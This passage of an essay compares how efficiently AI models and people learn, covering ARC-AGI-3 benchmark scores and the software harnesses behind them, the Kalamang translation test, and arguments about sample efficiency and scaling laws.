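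The blogger momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, called the contrast between this 100 per cent and the AI scores of below 1 per cent "basically p-hacking", or adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The criticism is fair for the 100 per cent, because that figure follows from how ARC Prize chose the games. momom2 also argued that the score is close to a yes-or-no measure of whether an AI system matches the best human. This is less convincing, because the standard comes from a middling finisher and AI systems have since earned many scores between 10 and 90 per cent.

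The players might also have done better if they had persisted longer. They could spend 20 minutes on a game before staff asked them to finish, but half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes. As in the ARC-AGI-2 tests, a $5 bonus for each game solved gave them a reason to leave hard ones early. ARC Prize excluded the sessions of a few people who rushed through the games with little effort.

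#### From 0.5 to 100 per cent in eight months

At the launch, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. The scores since then depend heavily on the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. These scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, as well as from the reports on the launch and on GPT-6 Astra:

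| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard software | Higher published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

News reports in September compared GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two models had used different software, and that TNW's own coverage had mistakenly made the same comparison. With the standard software, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

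Memory accounts for much of the remaining difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score roughly tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard software, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's software. Eight of the 11 people who tried that game had solved it.

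I think the scores with preserved reasoning are the fairer comparison with people, who didn't forget their reasoning after every move. A learner that loses its conclusions has to gather the same data again, so the standard software partly measures how well a model takes notes, a useful skill that the human players didn't need.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved, needed fewer moves than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model works out the rules of a game, it usually needs about as many moves as people do, or fewer. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people, even in games it could solve.

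However, the GPT-6 Astra run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while a person cost about $13 per game attempted, plus any bonus. People would be well ahead if the test counted computing costs instead of moves.

#### How new the games are

ARC Prize tried to make games that require only what it calls core knowledge: that objects persist and can collide, that shapes can be symmetrical or enclosed, that things fall, and that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and they don't rely on conventions such as green meaning "go". The designers also checked that the games differed from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

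Models can still have more prior knowledge of a test than its designers intended. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model correctly matched numbers to colours, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had trained on a lot of ARC-AGI data. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize made the hidden games different from the public ones so that such preparation would be less useful.

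People can also put knowledge into the software around a model. In a version of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97.1 per cent with software that researchers had designed after studying three other games. In another game, it scored zero with or without the software. In Chollet's terms, some of the 97.1 per cent came from the researchers' prior knowledge. ARC Prize therefore keeps results from specially designed software off its official ranking.

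### Learning from the prompt

Models tested on ARC-AGI-3 learn from the record of the game they are playing, while their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning. A person does something similar when they read the rules of a new card game and then play it.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that keeps notes as it works out the rules of a long game. It tries a few moves to test an idea about the rules, then saves to files the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any small programs it may reuse. These notes remain available after the early moves no longer fit in the model's context window.

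The agent ran on a single graphics processor without internet access and scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public ranking for ARC-AGI-3. Nobody trained its weights on the test games, although one submitted version used weights that had been given extra training beforehand. Its model, a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had also learned from a huge amount of text before it saw its first game. Measuring how much data the agent needed by counting only its moves treats all this earlier training as prior knowledge.

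An older experiment compares models with a person more directly. Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. In 2023 Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues gave language models a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, then asked them to translate new sentences. One person who had never studied Kalamang learned it from the same materials and took the same test.

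They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of letters it shared with a correct one. These were the best results:

| | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| The person | 51.6 | 57.0 |

In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could process the whole grammar book at once, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the person had.

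The model and the person had the same new data, which is rare in such comparisons, but they started with different knowledge. The model had read text in many languages and a good deal of linguistics, while the person knew far fewer languages but had a lifetime of using language to talk about real things. Only one person took the test, so nobody knows whether a typical adult with the same book would have scored 50 or given up early.

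## Whether learning speed is the better comparison

The median human speaks no Icelandic, but almost any child who grows up in Reykjavik learns it. Some writers on AI think people should compare machines with this ability to learn. In their view, human intelligence is mainly the ability to learn new skills from little data, which nearly everyone has, and the skills a typical person already has matter much less.

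### The case for comparing learners

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, gives several examples of people learning from far less data than AI systems. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo and Tesla have needed vastly more data. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, but AI systems trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work with one. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), about 50,000 to a million times as much.

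A 16-year-old already knows a lot about how objects move, so the driving example seems unfair. Patel replies that even if all 16 years count as training, Tesla and Waymo have used 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Sixteen years of waking life are about 93,000 hours. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay that disputes most such comparisons, says Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its software. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 3,600 times the teenager's waking life, although Tesla may not train on every mile. Waymo's 200 million miles on public roads are only about 70 times as much, so Patel's figure is right for Waymo only if the billions of miles it has simulated also count.

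Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued a similar view in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with Abram Demski about how soon AI might far surpass people. He thinks children form most of their concepts themselves. A child works out what chairs are and then attaches the word "chair" to the idea, whereas a language model gets most of its concepts from what people have written. He also thinks a person who somehow knew everything a language model knows could do many things the model can't.

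Yarrow Bouchard (2025) makes the strongest version of this argument in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, writing that general intelligence "means learning fast". Bouchard's example is AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. Bouchard expects AlphaStar to do well against a professional in a five-game match but to lose a 100-game match spread over a month, because the professional would learn its weaknesses while AlphaStar would keep playing the same way. If so, a ranking based on the five-game match would miss the professional's main advantage.

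Bouchard puts AlphaStar's practice against itself at 60,000 years and a professional's practice at a generous 23, which means the person learned more than 2,500 times as fast. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* calculates from the published details that AlphaStar practised for about 13,300 years, which would lower the ratio to about 580. But it notes that people can become competitive in well under a year of play. Using one year instead of 23 would raise the ratio to 13,300.

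### Does evolution count as training?

All these comparisons start at birth, when a child already has a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Some people therefore regard evolution as the human equivalent of pretraining. If they are right, the 200 million words are only the last part of a much longer training process.

Patel replies, much as *AI Learning Efficiency* does, that the human genome is too small to hold the results of such training, since the largest models take up terabytes. His figure of 3 gigabytes for the genome is about four times too high, and correcting it strengthens his argument. He thinks evolution probably gave people the equivalent of a good learning method and good goals, and that they acquire knowledge during their lives.

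A small amount of information can still be very valuable. The program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the finished model, but researchers needed decades to work out how to write it. Inborn curiosity may be another example. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that many learning programs failed at it. Agent57, a program that got extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on that game and on 56 others.

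Evolution may therefore explain much of the human advantage in learning, but the advantage remains. A company that wants to teach an AI system a trade needs to know how much data the system will require, whether or not people learn faster because of their genes.

### What the senses add

Word counts leave out the data from a child's senses. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that a child's eyes send about 300 terabytes to the brain by the age of 12. After allowing for how predictable text is, it concludes that this visual data contains about 15 times as much information as the text used to train a leading open model. If all the visual data counts, the child has had more data than the model.

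Patel answers that people who are blind or deaf from birth have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading may take in far fewer than 200 million words. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made the same point in a comment on the 300-terabyte estimate. He thinks that more than 99 per cent of sensory data is visual, so a blind child misses nearly all of it.

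This is good evidence that most visual data isn't necessary for learning to reason or talk, but it doesn't restore a million-fold gap. One per cent of the child's data would still be about a seventh of the model's text by the same measure, and nobody knows how much of that one per cent matters.

### Would larger models need less data?

The human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Patel estimates that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse does about as much as a parameter, which is very uncertain, the brain is 20 times as large as these models. Larger models need less data to reach a given level, so a model the size of the brain might learn much faster than current ones.

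Patel argues that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data. He relies on a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. This one comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, known as the Chinchilla paper:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the loss added by finite data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a at 0.34 and b at 0.28.

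The limit follows in a few steps. Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget can afford a model 1 per cent larger by using about 1 per cent less data. That change lowers the size penalty by about 0.34 per cent and raises the data penalty by about 0.28 per cent. At the best division of the budget, the gain and the loss are equal:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

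The size penalty is therefore b/a times the data penalty, and the two together come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. An infinitely large model has no size penalty. It reaches the same loss with a smaller amount of data, D′, for which

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

Rearranging gives the saving:

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, this is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. Most of the saving comes from the first few increases in size.

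The exact exponents are open to doubt. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the original paper's charts and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the errors worse. Their corrected exponents are about 0.35 and 0.37, which lower the limit to about 7:

| Increase in model size | Data saved, original exponents | Data saved, corrected exponents |
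|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times | 3.5 times |
| 20 times (Patel's estimate for the brain) | 4.5 times | 4.1 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times | 5.3 times |
| Infinite | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |

These figures apply to models that make the best use of a training budget. Developers often train smaller models on more data, because small models are cheaper to run. Such a model has a relatively large size penalty, so increasing its size helps more. Under the original exponents, if it were trained on ten times the best amount of data for its size, an infinitely large model could match it with 29 times less data. If it were trained on 100 times the best amount, the larger model would need 140 times less. Patel's factor of ten is therefore too low for some real models, but even 140 is far below 50,000.

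The formula is also least reliable for very large models with little data. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that its errors were largest when model size and data were most out of balance. They got better predictions by raising the sum of the two penalties to a power:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

The limit on the saving has the same form under this law. The best division of the budget satisfies the same condition, and k cancels when the two losses are equal. But the fitted values of a and b are different, so the value of the limit may change.

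Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, give a further reason for caution. For four published sets of training runs, they found formulas that fitted the results at least as well as the standard method's choice. When they extended these formulas to much larger training runs, the estimates of the computing power needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Extending a formula to an infinitely large model is even more extreme. If both of the original exponents were half as large, the limit would be 73 instead of 8.5.

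A 50,000-fold reduction in training data would require much smaller exponents than either estimate. Making current models larger is therefore unlikely, on its own, to let them learn from as few words as people do.

### Predicting words and having skills

The scaling law concerns loss, and people don't reach a low loss from their 200 million words. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared people with two small language models, GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, at guessing the next token in ordinary web text. People named the right token less often than either model. They also did worse on perplexity, which measures how much probability a predictor gives to the tokens that come next.

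Both models were weak even by 2022 standards, and neither could reason or write as well as an educated adult. Yet measuring skill by loss would rank people below a model that could barely hold a conversation. Guessing tokens is an unfamiliar task for people, and someone can be bad at it and still be an excellent proofreader.

This weakens Patel's conclusion that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". People may never reach a modern model's loss, however much they read, so the formula can't show how much less data they need to reach it. They quickly learn how to do things with language, but the formula doesn't measure that.

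A small improvement in prediction can also make a large difference to a skill. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the task 12 per cent of the time, and one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes it 82 per cent of the time. A larger model might therefore learn a particular skill from much less data than the formula suggests, or it might need just as much. The formula supports only the narrower claim that making models larger won't greatly reduce the amount of text they need to learn to predict text.

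### Learning after training

A model trained on trillions of tokens may then need very few to learn something new. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* observes that a leading model can often use a new notation after one example, or an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many moves as the human standard when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

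Patel thinks that models learn slowly even after pretraining. He writes that an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, but an AI system does. He points to companies that recruit experts to produce training data, with job listings for work as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. He says that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and that a model may attempt one practice problem hundreds or thousands of times where a student would try it once or twice.

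The listings show that AI companies buy a lot of specialised data, but they don't show how badly the models would do without it. A company with millions of customers might pay hundreds of experts to raise a model's success rate from 90 to 95 per cent. To measure how fast the model learns, researchers would have to give it and an educated person the same few examples of a new skill and compare the results. The Kalamang translation test did this, and the best model came close to matching the one person who took it.

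Benson-Tilsen had a different objection to learning from the prompt. He thought people rebuild their concepts when a new subject requires it, while a model mostly recombines the ones it learned in training. He expected this to remain true even if developers kept training a model on new material. Demski agreed that learning from the prompt was more limited than training, but expected longer prompts and more practice at reasoning to improve it. He thought that to get better at mathematics, a model would at some point have to invent new abstractions while working on a proof.

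A model also loses what it learns from a prompt unless it, or the software around it, saves notes. A person who has studied Kalamang for a month still knows some of it a month later. The ARC-AGI-3 results are therefore good evidence that models can learn a short game quickly, but weak evidence that they could learn a profession on the job.

Byrnes proposed a harder test in his comments. A developer would let a general learning program spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then give it 30 hours of driving practice. He argued that no existing program could learn to drive this way, because companies would have found it much easier than what they actually did. The essay's author replied that a program able to do it might be too large for a car's computer. Tesla's has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters, thousands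 of times fewer than the brain's synapses. That may explain why nobody sells such a car, but a laboratory could run the experiment on larger computers, and nobody has reported a success.

### Can developers close the gap?

Demski once believed that language models would inevitably need far more data than people, because they had to memorise many cases where a person would learn one general rule. The BabyLM Challenge changed his mind. By his account, small teams modified their models' designs and trained them repeatedly on the same text, and roughly matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, using about as much text as a person gets. He argued that a company with a large budget might reach GPT-4's level or higher in the same way.

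Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed, asking, "Ok… so it does much worse, you're saying?" He predicted that in the next few years no model would match the language models of 2025 with 300 times less training data, and later considered raising the figure to 1,000 or 3,000. He explained that he meant no model would match them after reading only ten times as many books as a well-read person has read by age 40.

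That test requires more than fast learning. The leading models of 2025 could state facts about thousands of subjects, many of which do not appear in anything ten people have read. No person could pass the test either. A fairer target would be to reason and converse as well as an educated adult after training on what that adult has read. The BabyLM entries fell far short of this target, so they leave the question open.

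Developers have also had little reason to use data sparingly. New text from the internet has been cheap, and *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that using more text usually costs less than getting more from each page. But training on the same text four times can lower a model's loss almost as much as training on four times as much text. In another method, a model finds pairs of related documents in its training text, learns to write one from the other, and then produces new documents to train on. Models trained this way got up to 60 per cent of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given.

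*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested how much less data developers would need if they had unlimited computing power. It combined larger models, repeated reading, stronger protection against memorising the text, and groups of models that pool their predictions. Together these reduced the data needed by a factor of about five, which is useful but tiny compared with 50,000.

Results from video games suggest that a system can save even more data by practising in its imagination. Dreamer 4, a program that learns to predict what will happen in Minecraft, learned to find diamonds from 2,500 hours of recorded play without playing the game itself. It did better than earlier programs that had used 100 times as much data. Byrnes objected that imagined practice should also count when comparing machines with brains. A person who replays a chess game in their head has less time to observe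 the world, while a computer can replay millions of games. For a developer who is short of data, however, the extra computation matters little.

### Does slow learning limit what AI can do?

The gap in learning speed matters less if a slow learner can do everything its users want. Bouchard wrote in 2025 that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any scientific field, and that a system unable to adapt from a small amount of data could not do research as people do. In 2026 AI models have proved major theorems, including the Navier–Stokes result by an internal OpenAI model, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Bouchard's argument therefore fails, because either slow learners can do original research or these models do not learn slowly in the way that matters for research.

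Patel himself accepts that inefficient training can be worth the money. Nobody would train a person who had to read every public program on GitHub, a code-sharing website, before becoming competent, because that person could still work on only one project at a time. A model trained on all of it can serve millions of customers at once. Suppose it costs $100,000 to train an accountant and $1 billion to train a model to do the same work. The model costs 10,000 times as much to train, but if it does the work of a million accountants, that comes to $1,000 per accountant's worth of work.

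One reader of Patel's essay objected to the interest in learning speed. He compared it to the career mistake of working on weaknesses instead of making the most of strengths, and argued that current methods would transform the world anyway. Patel replied that companies were right to keep developing those methods, but that studying the differences between people and AI shows what remains to be solved before AGI. He added that if AI systems that learn slowly are already this powerful, systems that also learned as fast as people would be "far scarier and wilder".

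Slow learning is a more serious limit where data is scarce. Bouchard's examples are psychotherapy, where privacy prevents therapists from recording most sessions, and private business negotiations. A factory may also use a machine that appears in no videos. A new worker can learn to operate it from a colleague in a few days, but an AI system that needed thousands of examples would never get them. Work that keeps changing poses a similar problem because the examples go out of date. But a model may not need examples of the exact job if it can apply what it learned elsewhere, as the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest it sometimes can.

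AI companies hope automated researchers will find a more efficient way for AI to learn. Those researchers would themselves be slow learners, but a slow learning process can produce a faster one if it has enough time or computing power. Evolution is a far slower learning process than any AI system, and it produced the human brain. Nobody knows how much time or computing power the automated researchers would need.

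### Which human learner?

People differ in how fast they learn as well as in what they can do, so "the human learner" might seem as vague as "the median human". In the odd-one-out experiment from the 1960s, the fastest people needed about a fifth as many trials as the slowest group of children. Some adults pass a driving test after 20 hours of practice, while others need several times as many.

Prior knowledge affects how fast people learn, even within one group of people. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues changed the appearance of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise its objects. Monsters, for example, became plain blocks. When the researchers hid the main visual clues together, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to more than 20, even though the rules of the game were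 the same.

A gap of several orders of magnitude would remain despite these differences. If leading models train on 50,000 times as many words as a typical adult has met, they still train on 500 times as many as someone who needed 100 times the typical amount. The conclusion is therefore the same whether models are compared with the median adult, the median graduate or the fastest learner in the country. With the median human as the yardstick, the choice of population matters, because a bookkeeping score can be above the median adult's but below the median bookkeeper's.

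But the choice of which person sets the standard is unimportant only where the gap is that large. On ARC-AGI-3 and the Kalamang test, people and models are within a factor of about two of each other, so the choice matters again. GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than a middling player who finished them, but a more efficient player might have beaten it.

The choice of what counts as data makes a much larger difference than the choice of person:

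| What counts as a person's data | Data used to train a leading model, by comparison |
|---|---|
| Words heard and read by adulthood | 50,000 to a million times as much |
| Words and all the senses by adulthood, on Patel's estimate | Around 1,000 times as much |
| Information from the eyes by the age of 12, on the estimate in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* | About a fifteenth as much |

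The last two rows differ mainly because there is no agreed way to convert what a child sees into an amount of text. The choice of what to count can therefore reverse a claim about the human learner, though such a claim depends less on which person is meant than a claim about the median human does.
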